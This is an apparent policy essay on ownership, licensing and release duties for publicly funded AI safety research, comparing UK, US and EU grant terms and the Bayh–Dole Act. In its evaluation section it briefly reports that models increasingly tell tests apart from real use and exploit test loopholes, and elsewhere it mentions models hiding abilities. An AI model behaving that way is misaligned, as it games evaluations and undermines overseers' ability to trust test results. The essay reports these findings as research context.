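# Who should own and disseminate the results of publicly funded AI safety research

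## What public money pays for in AI safety research, and which legal rights apply to it

AI safety research is the study of what AI systems can do, how they work inside, and how to make them behave as people intend. Companies that build AI do much of it, and governments pay for some. In 2023 the United Kingdom hosted a summit on the subject at Bletchley Park and set up a public institute to test AI models. The United States, Canada and others created institutes of their own. These institutes and the ordinary research councils give out grants, most of which produce something, such as a paper, a program or a trained model. Someone then holds title to the result, which means owning it legally rather than only having permission to use it.

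Who should own the results of publicly funded AI safety research, and who should have a duty to share them, is an open policy question. A university might post a new tool for anyone to use, license it to one company, or leave it on a server when the grant runs out. If only one company can use an inspection tool, only that company's models become easier to check.

### Three kinds of research

Evaluation research builds tests of how a model behaves and what it can do, including dangerous things such as helping with a cyberattack. One output is Inspect, a software framework for writing and running such tests, which the UK's institute released in 2024 under the MIT License, an open licence that permits nearly any use. Good tests are getting harder to make. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes models that increasingly tell tests apart from real use and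 exploit loopholes in the tests. *AI Forge* (2026), a guide for university teams published by the US defence research agency DARPA, states that results from today's fixed benchmarks do not credibly predict how an AI agent will perform in the real world.

Interpretability research tries to make a model's behaviour understandable to people, often by tracing which internal mechanisms produced an output. Many current methods show only that an internal feature was correlated with a decision, but DARPA wants causal claims that an operator can test. NNsight, a software library from a US federally funded project at Northeastern University, lets researchers read and alter a large model's internal activity while it runs.

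Safety-training research changes the model itself, through its training data, objective or procedure. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK institute removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The model resisted long attempts to teach it the removed material, and the team released it for others to study.

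### Six classes of output and four rights

Four legal rights do most of the work in deciding who can use such things.

Copyright arises automatically when someone writes something original, such as an article or a program. The owner can stop others from copying, adapting or distributing the work. In most rich countries, this right lasts until 70 years after the author's death. Copyright covers only the expression, so anyone may use a paper's method to write their own program that does the same job.

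A patent gives broader protection but is harder to get. The inventor has to apply and show that the invention is new, not obvious and of a kind that patent law covers. The owner can then stop anyone in the country that granted the patent from making, using or selling the invention for up to 20 years from filing, even someone who invented it independently.

Trade-secret law covers information that is valuable because it is secret, for as long as the holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The holder can sue someone who stole or leaked it, but not a rival who worked it out independently. Contracts can restrict almost anything, but they bind only the people who agreed to them.

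| Output | Rights that can attach | What the owner can stop | What the owner cannot stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | Copyright | Copying and republishing the text | Use of the ideas |
| Methods | Patent, if the method qualifies; trade secret before publication | With a patent, any use of the method; with a secret, use by people who took it improperly | Without a patent, anyone's use of a published method |
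| Software | Copyright; sometimes a patent on the method it runs; trade secret in unreleased code | Copying, changing and distributing the code | An independent rewrite, unless a patent covers the method |
| Model weights and other trained artefacts | Trade secret and contract; copyright is doubtful | Theft, and use that breaks licence terms | Much of what people do with a public copy if they never accepted the terms |
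| Test sets | Copyright; database right in the UK and EU; trade secret and contract while the questions stay secret | Copying, and disclosure by people with access | Someone else's test of the same skill |
| Know-how | Trade secret; employment and confidentiality contracts | Disclosure of particular secrets by staff and partners | Staff taking their general skill to the next job |

Copyright in a paper depends on who employs the author. US law gives no domestic copyright to works that federal employees write as part of their job, so anyone in the US can copy a government scientist's paper from the first day. The UK government keeps Crown copyright but licenses most of its work for reuse. The report by Bengio and colleagues, for example, carries a Crown notice and the Open Government Licence, which lets anyone copy and adapt the text if they acknowledge the source. The public therefore has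 nearly the same freedom to reuse government papers in both countries. University authors usually own their papers, and often sign the copyright over to a journal.

Legal rights in model weights are harder to establish. Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training sets inside a model. No person chooses them individually, and copyright developed to protect the work of human authors, so lawyers disagree about whether it covers weights at all. Developers who release a model therefore rely on licence terms, which are easier to enforce against a company that signed them than against a stranger with a reposted copy. It is also unclear whether copyright covers smaller trained artefacts, such as the dictionaries of internal features that interpretability researchers extract from models.

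Know-how is the class of research output that funders can control least through rules. It includes knowing which prompts draw out an ability that a model does not readily show, and whether a failed run means a weak model or a badly built test. People pass this on mostly by working together. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the Alignment Project, a British grant fund for research on making AI do what people intend, offers mentoring from government scientists as well as money, possibly for this reason.

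Of the six classes, patents can plainly reach one, methods, and through methods some software. Even there the law excludes mathematical methods and abstract ideas as such, and how far an AI technique escapes that exclusion is a matter of dispute. Three projects that the Alignment Project's organisers chose to show the range of their portfolio, in the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, give a feel for the proportions:

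- Dirk Bergemann at Yale, Stephen Morris at MIT and colleagues are applying the economics of rules and incentives to the control of AI systems. The likely products are theory and papers, and nobody can patent a theorem.
- LawZero, a non-profit, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Its results will probably be code, trained models and a good deal of know-how.
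- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing Energy Conserving Descent, an algorithm for adjusting a model's weights during training, whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. This is the closest of the three to an invention, and if it speeds up training it would have a market well outside safety. But Silverstein and a co-author described the basic algorithm in print in 2022, so only later improvements could support a new patent.

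Three showcase projects are not a sample, so the point rests more on the kinds of output they produced than on any count. The kind of output matters because the best-known law on who owns publicly funded results, the US Bayh–Dole Act of 1980, deals with inventions. It lets universities, non-profits and small firms keep title to inventions made with federal money, but it does not settle who may use a test set or a set of weights. Counting outputs could understate the importance of patents, since a single patent on a training method would cover every program that runs it. Method patents therefore deserve serious attention, but they don't help a researcher who needs access to someone else's test questions.

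### Why markets produce too little of it

Private firms, left alone, would do less of this research than society would want, for two reasons. First, one user's use of a result does not reduce another's. If five developers run the same interpretability tool, it works no worse for the fifth. Second, much of the benefit goes to people who neither produced the result nor paid for it. Richard Nelson in 1959 and Kenneth Arrow in 1962 made this argument about research and invention in general. It fits safety work closely, because people who benefit when an accident is prevented mostly don't know it.

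Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a test for some dangerous ability costs £2 million to build and would be worth £500,000 to each of ten developers and £20 million to the public. The total benefit would be £25 million, yet no developer would pay for the test alone. The ten could split the cost and all still gain, but each would gain more by waiting for the other nine to pay.

DARPA, the US defence research agency, makes a version of this case for its own programme. It argues that industry underfunds problems such as certifying an AI system for life-or-death military use because they have no quick commercial payoff. DARPA is justifying its own spending here, and its claim covers only national-security needs, not safety research in general. Developers have private reasons to make their models reliable, since customers dislike products that misbehave, so the funding gap should be widest where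 the harm falls on third parties. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which developed the programme jointly with DARPA, calls the work precompetitive, meaning that rivals can share it because it comes before the stage at which they compete.

The usual way to encourage the production of goods like a safety test is to give the producer a right to exclude others, so that it can charge for access. But once the test exists, letting another developer run it costs almost nothing, so a fee that keeps developers away wastes benefits the test could have provided. The argument for exclusion is much weaker when taxpayers have already paid for the production. How much weaker depends on the work that remains. A company that must still spend heavily to turn a prototype into something others can use may want protection before it starts.

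Test questions are a partial exception to this, because use can reduce their value. The maker of a held-out test set keeps its questions secret so that no model can train on them, and the set becomes less useful as copies spread. Giving this one class of output to everybody can destroy what the public paid for.

### How much governments spend

The clearest figures come from the UK. In October 2025 its science and technology ministry published plans to give the AI Security Institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30 (DSIT, 2025). According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the government added £120 million a year later, equal to two years of that planned budget. This was part of a package that Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) put at around £600 million, but most of the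 rest goes to biosecurity, cyber defence and support for British firms. The institute's money also has to pay for its own testing of new models, so only part of it reaches outside researchers.

The Alignment Project's first round awarded £27 million in grants to 60 projects, an average of £450,000, with a ceiling of £1 million, according to the Alignment Project. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, so roughly one in thirteen succeeded. Only part of the £27 million is public money. The fund opened in July 2025 with £15 million, and £5.6 million of the later additions came from OpenAI. The UK government also lists Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and several philanthropies as backers, along with public bodies from the UK, Canada and Australia. A separate Challenge Fund, which the UK government puts at £5 million, offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project.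 An earlier scheme on risks to society's critical systems selected 20 projects, according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page.

DSIT's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper* puts the main public research funder's general AI strategy at £1.6 billion over four years, or about £400 million a year, compared with the institute's £60 million.

In the US, Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026 to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal counterpart of the British institute. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) covers a bill that would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that level insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. Research grants come through other channels,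 and the one most clearly about safety is AI Forge, the DARPA and NSF programme for university work on interpretability, control and robustness. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a notice to universities, mentions several awards a year of $750,000 to $3 million or more, each lasting up to a year. If "several" means five, the total is about $4 million to $15 million or more a year.

Canada's 2024 federal budget set aside C$50 million over five years for a national AI safety institute, or about C$10 million a year across 2025 and 2026. The European Union's spending is the hardest to estimate, and any total would be a guess. Its AI Office put out a tender of about €9 million in 2025 for technical help in assessing the risks of general-purpose models, but other relevant projects draw on Horizon Europe, the EU's general research programme, which has no separate budget for AI safety.

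These sums are small compared with what AI developers spend. Reuters reports that Anthropic's operating expenses last year were more than $12 billion, around 150 times the British institute's planned annual budget. Most of that has nothing to do with safety, so the ratio reflects the organizations' overall size rather than their spending on safety. But because developers have far more money, a public grant achieves little unless they use its results.

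### Diffusion, capture and incentive

An ownership rule can be judged by three effects, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Diffusion is the spread of a result to developers and researchers who did not produce it, and it is measured by use. The best evidence would be a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable models, reporting that it ran a publicly funded test before a release, or a second team building its own work on the tool. Citations and download counts are weaker evidence, since researchers cite many papers whose code they have never opened and automated systems inflate download counts. Free use is harder to detect than use under an exclusive licence (permission for one user that shuts out all others), because an exclusive licence leaves a contract behind, while someone who takes an MIT-licensed tool need not tell anyone.

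Commercial capture happens when one firm gains control over a publicly funded result, so that others lose access or the public pays for it again. Evidence would be a developer that was refused a licence, or a government buying back a tool that its own grant had funded. Making money from a public result is not enough to show capture. A firm that builds a product on open code is contributing to diffusion if the code stays open. Company money in a public fund is capture only if the contribution buys some say over who gets the results.

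Incentive is the effect of a rule on whether people and institutions keep producing the research. It is the hardest of the three to observe because it requires comparing similar researchers under different rules, or comparing research before and after a rule changed. The 800 applications to the Alignment Project show that many people want the money, but not whether ownership terms deterred anyone, since no parallel round offered the same grants on different terms. The Challenge Fund rightly asks for research that would not otherwise occur, but every applicant has a reason to say their project qualifies.

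AI Forge offers slightly better evidence of whether sharing requirements deter universities. DARPA told universities that it intends participants to share the intellectual property from funded projects, preferably under a licence such as the MIT licence, and that any university unwilling to accept this should not respond. An undated page on the AI Forge site lists 129 participating institutions. That suggests the condition did not deter many universities, but joining a forum requires little commitment, and the same page showed no active projects.

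## How funding agreements allocate ownership

The funding agreement, which the funder and the recipient sign before any money moves, binds the research team. It determines who holds title to the results, what the funder may do with them, and what the recipient has to release. Universities that joined AI Forge accepted a sharing condition before they had a contract to read. Public funders of AI safety work mostly leave title with whoever did the research. Their release requirements differ, and few of them make anyone responsible for checking that the release happened.

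### The British grants

Britain's Systemic AI Safety Grants paid up to £200,000 a project for research on how infrastructure, health care, the media and other parts of society could withstand the effects of AI. The AI Safety Institute (AISI), now called the AI Security Institute, ran the scheme with UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder. According to AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, a set of answers for applicants, recipients own the intellectual property they generate but must make "every reasonable effort" to make their findings public and release any software under an open-source licence. UKRI can agree to an exception in writing.

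The sentence imposes a duty to release, but a loose one. On a strict reading, "every reasonable effort" applies to the software as well as the findings, so a recipient who tried and failed to release its code would have complied. The duty has no deadline, and the recipient chooses the open-source licence, which affects how widely the code is used. The MIT licence lets a company build the code into a closed product. A copyleft licence such as the GPL requires anyone who distributes a modified version to publish their source code on the same terms, so some companies keep such code out of their products. Whether model weights count as software is also debatable.

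The written exceptions make sense for findings that would be dangerous to publish. But the rule does not require UKRI to announce them, so an outsider who finds no code for a project can't tell whether the project broke the rule or had an exception.

Companies could join these projects as partners by contributing cash or in-kind support, and AISI left the partners to agree among themselves on rights to the results, within the limits of subsidy law. Because the duty to disseminate falls on the grant recipient, a partner could argue that the duty did not cover the results it produced. Programme officers kept in regular contact with the teams, which would have given them a natural opportunity to ask about release. But AISI's main stated success criteria for the first phase were finding directions for larger grants and building a shared understanding of the field.

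The Alignment Project, which came later, has no such duty in its standard terms. DSIT's *Grant Funding Agreement* is the template for projects that the science ministry funds directly. Clause 17 gives the recipient title to everything it produces, and gives the government a worldwide, royalty-free, irrevocable licence that it can sub-license to others. The permitted uses are very wide, including publishing the material and selling products that contain it, but they are narrowed by the licence's stated purpose of "supporting other projects".

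So the ministry could give a funded interpretability tool to another grantee, and probably to a company working with AISI on a test. The wording might also allow it to post the tool on a public website, on the ground that some project would benefit, but a university that had sold rights in the tool to a company would have reason to object.

Even with that limit, the licence guards against commercial capture. A university may still grant one firm an exclusive licence, but the government would keep the right to supply the same tool to others, so the firm would presumably pay less. Developers outside government-backed projects gain little from this.

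The template also has no clause obliging the recipient to hand over code or weights, and a right to copy them is of little use without a copy. It requires performance reports, and AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) adds a final report on outcomes and deliverables. The ministry can also ask for an exit plan covering the transfer of the work when the grant ends. A cooperative team would send the files if asked, but a team that has just founded a company might not, which would leave the government with a licence to work it can't access.

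The template lets the ministry require release in a particular project. One annex is a blank table of milestones, and the ministry pays monthly in arrears, so a sponsor could write "code published under the MIT licence" into the table and withhold the last payment until the code appeared. The template already counts the cost of publishing results as eligible spending on research grants. Adding such a milestone may be the easiest fix, but it relies on each project's sponsor thinking of it.

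Some of the drafting suggests a general-purpose government form that nobody fully adapted to research. The licence covers material that the recipient produces during the funding period, without limiting it to the funded project. The recipient is normally a whole university, so if one laboratory received six months of funding, a literal reading would give the government a licence over everything the university wrote in that time. But another definition classes unconnected work from the same period as background, which stays with its owner, and a court would probably read the licence narrowly. Applicants have little chance to change the wording before signing, because AISI told them that the agreement is typically not negotiable.

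### Whether Alignment Project grantees may publish

Clause 12 of the template covers confidentiality, and DSIT defines confidential information to include whatever the parties develop while carrying out the funded work. That description fits research results, so a grantee who read only the clause and this definition might conclude that every paper needs DSIT's consent.

Clause 12 covers only confidential information "belonging to the Authority", meaning the ministry, which the recipient may not disclose without written consent. Under clause 17 the recipient owns its own output, so a university can publish what its own people produced. The university must acknowledge the government's support, but the clause requiring this does not give the government a right to approve papers.

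Ownership is less clear when government scientists contribute. Each project has a research sponsor from AISI, typically with monthly calls. Suppose a sponsor supplies prompts that draw a hidden ability out of a model, and the team builds its experiment around them. Clause 17 covers material that the recipient and its representatives produce, and the sponsor is neither. The prompts probably belong to the ministry, so the team would need written consent to publish them.

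A finding that emerged from conversation between the two sides is harder still to assign to one of them. The agreement has no test for when information belongs to one party, and English law does not generally treat information as property. The exceptions help a little, since the definition excludes information that was already public and information the recipient already held or developed independently. Clause 12 also lets both sides keep using general techniques and know-how in their normal work. Still, uncertainty about publishing is greatest in the closest collaborations, where know-how passes most easily. A team can remove most of that uncertainty by getting written consent at the start, before anyone knows whether the result will be awkward.

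The template lets a team publish its own work without asking, but in the clarification document AISI told applicants that they should clarify requirements with the funder before disseminating results. AISI also said it would decide any publication restrictions case by case, depending on the project and on who was paying. The signed agreement should prevail, because it ranks its component documents in order of authority and the clarification document does not appear to be one of them. But a researcher who wants a second grant will probably ask anyway, and an informal request can delay a paper as much as a formal one.

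Another applicant asked how the programme would make outputs accessible to the public. The reply cited "actionability", one of the selection criteria, and added that "[n]o specific operational measures to ensure accessibility were given."

### The American agreements

Most US federal research money moves through grants, cooperative agreements and procurement contracts, which normally carry the standard Bayh–Dole clause on inventions. Congress has also authorised certain agencies to use "other transactions", a separate type of agreement, so that they can work with organisations that would refuse ordinary government terms. In these agreements, the agency and the recipient can negotiate ownership without starting from the standard clause.

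For one AI programme outside safety, DARPA says it may use procurement contracts, cooperative agreements or two types of "other transaction" agreement, so two teams in the same programme might own their results on different terms. Under DARPA's model agreement, *Other Transaction for Research*, proposers may suggest edits, but they have to give reasons for any that are more than administrative, and DARPA can refuse them. A large company with its own contract lawyers would probably benefit more from this negotiation than a small laboratory.

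AI Forge has moved towards openness. In its June 2026 notice, DARPA preferred open licensing but asked only for sharing among participants. In later answers to applicants, AI Forge says projects should use permissive open-source licensing and encourages Apache 2.0. Other equally permissive licences need government approval.

The forum consists of American universities, frontier developers and government bodies, most of them in defence and intelligence. If results were shared only with these participants, a Canadian researcher or a small American start-up would not receive them. An open licence such as Apache largely solves this problem even if the university sends its code only to members, because any member may republish it.

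Apache 2.0 also deals with patents, which the MIT licence does not mention. Each contributor to Apache-licensed code grants users a licence to any of its patents that its contribution would otherwise infringe. A user who sues over a claim that the code infringes a patent loses that permission. A university therefore can't release a tool under Apache 2.0 and then charge the tool's users for a patent on the method inside it. But the permission covers the code rather than the method, so a developer that wrote its own version from scratch could still need a patent licence. Frontier developers often rewrite research code to fit their own systems.

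The published terms do not name an owner, but universities presumably keep title, because only an owner or someone with the owner's authority can grant an Apache licence. The published terms also set no release date. They are guidance, and the binding terms are in the subcontract that each selected university negotiates with Riverside Research, the non-profit organisation that runs the process. DARPA evidently expected these negotiations to be difficult, since it asked universities whether they had ever signed such a subcontract within 30 days and, if not, which terms held them up, giving intellectual property and publication restrictions as examples.

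Two features still favour publication. The work has to qualify as fundamental research, a category in US policy for research whose results people ordinarily publish and share widely. Universities also have to disclose background intellectual property, meaning what they already own and plan to build on, whether open or closed. Disclosure lets reviewers see when an "open" tool needs a proprietary component to run, but it doesn't open the component. Reviewers therefore have to be willing to reject the project or bargain over it.

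Each project ends with a demonstration to the forum's governing council, but this does not make the results public. The forum's website has a counter for published outcomes, which started at zero, and an outsider could at least compare it with the number of finished projects.

The Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy (DOE) programme that applies AI to science and energy, is not a safety programme, but DOE thought harder than most funders about what an AI project produces when it drafted the agreements. In DOE's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026), each award combines a funding agreement with one of two patent appendices and one of two data rights appendices, "Open" or "Proprietary". DOE shares editable versions during award negotiations, so the choice of appendices seems to be negotiable.

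DOE defines data as recorded information in any form, so the data appendix would cover source code and model weights as well as datasets. For a typical safety project, the choice between open and proprietary terms would apply to nearly everything except patents.

DOE uses the term "AI Artifact" for the outputs themselves. It covers datasets, code, prompts, synthetic data, documentation, test suites and models, including their parameters and weights. The Systemic AI Safety Grants, by contrast, leave open whether weights fall under a rule about software. DOE's term applies to artefacts that a team "created, used, or improved", which on its own would include a company's existing model if the project merely ran it, so DOE has a narrower term for artefacts that the project itself developed. A safety funder could borrow both definitions almost unchanged.

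DOE leaves team members to divide the rights to project artefacts among themselves, in an agreement they must sign within 90 days of the award. DOE receives a copy with business-sensitive passages removed and gets unlimited rights in it. A university that needs a large company's data or computing power would be negotiating from a weak position and against a deadline.

The sample terms on curated data and models show how much can stay closed. The awardee may mark what it delivers as protected, apart from:

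- a summary report
- general test or performance results
- general data on progress towards the department's technical targets
- research data that appears in publications

The public could learn that a model performed well without being able to examine it. Scientists are supposed to get access to the model through a government cloud platform, which would be enough for many purposes. Tracing a model's internal mechanisms requires access to its weights or the activity inside the network, and whether the platform would allow that depends on how DOE builds it.

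The Genesis terms are strong on enforcement. Under the milestone version of the agreement, DOE pays only after it accepts the deliverable. The awardee must also certify that it holds sufficient rights in every dataset, library and pre-trained model used to produce the result, and must disclose any inventions before it requests payment. The Alignment Project could use its monthly payments in the same way, but its agreement has no standard term that makes them conditional on releasing the results. This comparison slightly overstates DOE's advantage, since its terms secure delivery to the government and not to the public.

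### European programmes, ARIA and government staff

Horizon Europe allocates ownership in the same way. The participants that generate a result own it, jointly if nobody can separate their contributions. EU institutions may use results for their own policy work but not commercially. Participants must disseminate results as soon as feasible, subject to protecting intellectual property, security and their own legitimate interests. They must also provide immediate open access to peer-reviewed papers.

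Horizon projects usually involve several organisations, which can delay publication. A participant must notify the others before it publishes, normally 15 days ahead, and any of them can object by showing that publication would significantly harm its legitimate interests. In a safety project, a company partner might object on these grounds to a paper describing flaws in its model. However, participants must also make their best efforts to exploit the results for up to four years after funding ends, and if the results have not been exploited after one year, they must advertise them on a public platform.

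Procurement can instead give the funder ownership of the results. The EU's AI Office buys technical help this way, as in its 2025 tender on general-purpose models. The European Commission's standard service contract transfers ownership of newly created results to the Union, while the contractor keeps its older material and licenses it. If the tender follows that model, one public body can decide whether to release a test or keep it secret, without having to persuade a university or start-up. The drawback is that the contractor loses its reason to maintain the work once the contract ends, so the Commission has to maintain it or pay someone else to.

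The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government created to fund high-risk research, runs a programme called Safeguarded AI. ARIA generally lets the people it funds own what they create and sets further conditions for each programme. Parliament exempted ARIA from the Freedom of Information Act, so members of the public can't use the Act to get a grant agreement from the agency, though they can request it from the university that signed it.

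Government employees also produce safety research, but without a grant agreement. Papers and software that US federal employees write on the job have no domestic copyright. Anyone in the US who obtains the software can copy it, sell it or build it into a closed product, and the agency can't use copyright to require credit. The government may still claim copyright abroad, and it can own copyrights that others transfer to it. It can also patent its employees' inventions and license the patents, in some cases to a single company.

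These rules cover only federal employees. Contractors run all but one of DOE's seventeen national laboratories and employ the scientists there. With the department's permission, a contractor can claim copyright in software its scientists write. If a federal employee and a contractor's scientist work on the same evaluation, their code may therefore have different legal status, even within a single file.

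The British government holds Crown copyright in code written by civil servants, so it can set licence terms for that code. It gave away nearly all its rights in Inspect, but it could have chosen a copyleft licence to keep companies' improvements public. A US agency does not have that option at home for code written by its own staff, which is free of copyright there. Neither country's copyright rule requires anyone to publish code. A program with no copyright may stay on a government server, unavailable unless someone obtains it through a freedom of information request.

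| Programme or source | Who holds title | What the funder may do | What the recipient must release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants (UK) | Recipient | The applicant guidance mentions no government licence | Findings and software, as far as reasonable effort allows |
| Alignment Project, ministry-funded (UK) | Recipient | Use, publish and sub-license to support other projects | Nothing, unless a milestone requires it |
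| AI Forge (US) | University, by implication | Approve licences other than Apache 2.0 | Project results under a permissive licence |
| Genesis Mission (US) | Team members, as they agree among themselves | Depends partly on the "Open" or "Proprietary" appendix | Deliverables to the government, much of which the awardee may mark as protected |
| Horizon Europe (EU) | Participants that produced the result | Use it for policy, not commercially | Open-access papers; other results subject to legitimate interests |
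| EU AI Office service contracts | European Union, under the Commission's standard terms | Release it or keep it confidential | Nothing directly; the Commission decides |
| ARIA (UK) | Recipient, generally | Varies by programme | Varies by programme |
| Federal employees' work (US) | No domestic copyright; the government can own patents | Publish, withhold or patent | No general duty |
| Civil servants' work (UK) | The Crown | License on any terms | No general duty |

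### Short projects and several funders

Timing weakens most of the release duties in the table. AISI recommended four to six months for the Alignment Project grants it funds directly. Peer review often takes longer than that, and cleaning up code for others to use tends to come last, after the money has run out. The template agreement lasts only for the funding period. The government can audit the recipient for seven years afterwards, but the audits cover spending and compliance with the agreement, so they don't check for release unless the agreement requires it. Horizon Europe's obligations continue after the project ends, which better fits how research reaches other people.

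When a funding programme has more than one funder, each can set its own terms. In the Alignment Project, DSIT's template agreement covers only the projects that DSIT funds, and DSIT warns that other backers may use agreements with different conditions. Two teams chosen by the same process in the same cohort could therefore face different limits on publishing.

Whether funders' terms conflict within one project depends largely on the kind of right each funder takes. Non-exclusive licences are compatible, so if a university builds a tool with British and American public money, both governments can hold a permanent licence to it and the university can still publish the code. Requirements about how to release the code can conflict. If a team has promised one funder a permissive licence but built its tool on someone else's GPL code, it can't release the combined program under Apache 2.0 alone,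 because the GPL requires the whole program to carry GPL terms when distributed. The Systemic AI Safety Grants would have accepted a GPL release, but AI Forge presumably would not.

When a project has several funders, the strictest confidentiality terms apply to all of the work. If a company pays a tenth of the costs and its contract includes pre-publication review (a right to see or delay papers before they appear), any delay applies to the whole paper, including the nine-tenths that the public funded.

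Funders can find out about a co-funder's restrictive terms if they ask. The Alignment Project allows co-funding, and AISI told applicants only that they must declare it. The template goes further, requiring a recipient to notify the ministry before it receives any outside contribution to the project. The ministry can refuse at its sole discretion, so it can keep out money with restrictive conditions. But the notice has to state only the amount, purpose and source of the money, not the other funder's terms on ownership or publication. An official could therefore approve a contribution without learning that it gave the other funder a veto over the paper. Requiring recipients to include a copy of those terms with the notice would close this gap.

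## University ownership under the Bayh–Dole Act and the rights the government keeps

Unless the funder used an "other transaction" agreement, a university doing federally funded safety research has normally accepted the standard Bayh–Dole clause, which lets it keep title to its researchers' inventions. In return, the government gets a licence for its own use and march-in rights, which let it require the owner to license the invention to others. No agency has ever exercised march-in rights, though the Commerce Department threatened to use them against Harvard in 2025.

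### Government patents before 1980

Supporters of the Act usually start with the claim that, before it passed, the government held title to roughly 28,000 patents and had licensed fewer than 5% of them (Chan and Tierney, 2026, *Is The Government's Claim To University Patent Royalties A Better Deal*). Palmer (2026), in *Commercialized Federal Research Has Generated Trillions, Study Finds*, attributes the figure to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Supporters infer that inventions sit unused when the government owns them.

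Rebecca Eisenberg, a law professor at the University of Michigan, objected to that inference in *Public Research and Private Development* (1996). Most of the 28,000 patents came from Defense Department contractors, which could generally keep title if they wanted it. The government therefore ended up with inventions that companies had already turned down, and few people would have wanted a licence to them, whoever the owner was. The figure is also weak evidence about universities, which were not the main source of the patents.

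Recipients of federal money still sort their inventions this way. According to GAO's *Technology Transfer* (2026), they declined title to 21% of the inventions they disclosed in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, or about 10,300 inventions. In 72% of those cases they gave low commercial potential as the reason. If agencies took over all of these inventions and tried to license them, the agencies' success rate would probably look as bad as in the 1970s.

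Before 1980, whether the government owned an invention it had funded depended on the agency. Some agencies claimed the inventions they funded, some left them with the grantee and others had no stated rule (Contreras 2022, *Academic Technology Transfer*). The federal health department had let approved universities keep title under standing agreements since 1968, and NSF began doing so in 1973. The Act replaced these policies with one rule. This helped companies considering a licence, because they no longer had to work out which agency's policy applied, but the 5% figure doesn't measure how much it helped.

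### From disclosure to royalty

Suppose a computer scientist with an NSF grant devises a way to detect, from a model's internal activity, that the model is hiding an ability. If she conceived the method or first made it work under the grant, and patent law could protect it, then it is a subject invention. She reports it to her university's technology transfer office, which handles patents and licences. The clause then sets a timetable:

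1. The university discloses the invention to NSF within two months of her report.
2. It decides within two years of that disclosure whether to keep title, which the Act calls "electing" title. If the invention becomes public, it has about one year.
3. It applies for a patent within a year of electing title. It may start with a provisional application, which is a cheap placeholder, but must then file a full one within ten months.
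4. It tries to bring the invention into use, normally by licensing it to a company, and reports on progress every year.

If the university misses any of the first three deadlines, NSF can take title. But agencies usually grant extensions, and a university can request any amount of extra time to decide whether to keep title.

AI researchers tend to post papers as soon as they finish them, which tightens the timetable for patenting. US law gives inventors one year after their own publication to apply for a patent. European law has almost no such grace period, so posting a paper before applying usually rules out a European patent. A university that wants to patent a safety method has to decide quickly or ask the researcher to hold the paper back.

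The university also needs a properly worded assignment from its own staff. In *Stanford v. Roche* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that the Act does not automatically transfer an employee's invention to the university. Mark Holodniy, a research fellow at Stanford, had signed a promise to assign his inventions to the university in future. He then went to the company Cetus to learn a laboratory technique and signed a visitor's form that immediately assigned the resulting inventions to Cetus. Roche later bought the relevant rights from Cetus, and Stanford lost its patent suit over Roche's HIV tests. Since 2018 the standard clause has required universities to get written assignments from their employees, but a safety researcher who visits an AI company could still sign a conflicting form.

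Universities and other recipients kept title to about 56% of the roughly 50,000 inventions in GAO's data. They were still evaluating 18%, most of them recent, and classed 5% as unpatented research tools or biological materials. Small companies declined title to 8% of their inventions, compared with 23% for non-profits, partly because some small companies exist to develop and license patents. Contreras notes that when a university declines title, agencies seldom exercise their right to the invention. If the researcher has already published the method and nobody files for a patent in time, anyone can use it.

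A recipient that declines title has to choose a reason, and one option is "other", which includes software the recipient plans to release as open source and cases where the university could not reach the inventors. The "other" cases total about 1,500, or less than 3% of disclosures. Researchers release far more code than that, so most of them probably don't think of their code as an invention and never report it. Much AI safety work is likely to go unreported under the Bayh–Dole Act for the same reason.

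If the university finds a licensee, the Act requires it to share the royalties with the inventors and spend what remains, after expenses, on research or education. The Act does not set the inventors' share. Under the formulas Contreras lists, $1 million of net licensing revenue would bring the inventors about $283,000 at Stanford, $350,000 at Washington University in St. Louis and $375,000 at Rice. That could be a strong incentive for a researcher whose method someone would pay to license.

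### What followed the Act

Universities received 96 US patents in 1965 and almost 1,500 in 1992, according to Rebecca Henderson, Adam Jaffe and Manuel Trajtenberg. By 2024 the number was 6,761, according to the *Technical Appendix* from NCSES, the federal centre for science statistics. The Bayh-Dole Coalition, which lobbies to protect the Act, reports in *Measuring the Impact of American Innovation* (2026) that annual patents on federally supported inventions have grown more than 70-fold since 1980. By its count, universities owned about 60% of such patents in 2025 and the government 9%.

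It is hard to know how much of this growth the Act caused, because other things changed at about the same time. In 1980 the Supreme Court allowed a patent on a living organism, and in 1982 Congress created a specialised appeals court that turned out to favour patent owners. Biotechnology was also becoming an industry.

David Mowery, Richard Nelson, Bhaven Sampat and Arvids Ziedonis tried to separate these causes in *The Growth of Patenting and Licensing by U.S. Universities* (2001), using the records of three universities. Stanford and the University of California had licensed inventions actively before 1980, while Columbia built up its licensing afterwards. Biomedical inventions at the two experienced universities were already increasing in the 1970s, and Mowery and his colleagues found little sign that the Act changed what researchers there worked on. If the Act were the main cause, both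 universities should have changed course sharply after it passed. The researchers concluded that the Act was one of several causes, and that much of the growth would have happened without it.

The most profitable inventions support this reading. Stanford and the University of California applied in 1974 for their patent on recombinant DNA, a basic technique for splicing genes, and eventually licensed it nonexclusively to more than 400 companies. Columbia applied for its most lucrative patent, on inserting foreign genes into animal cells, in early 1980, months before Congress passed the Act.

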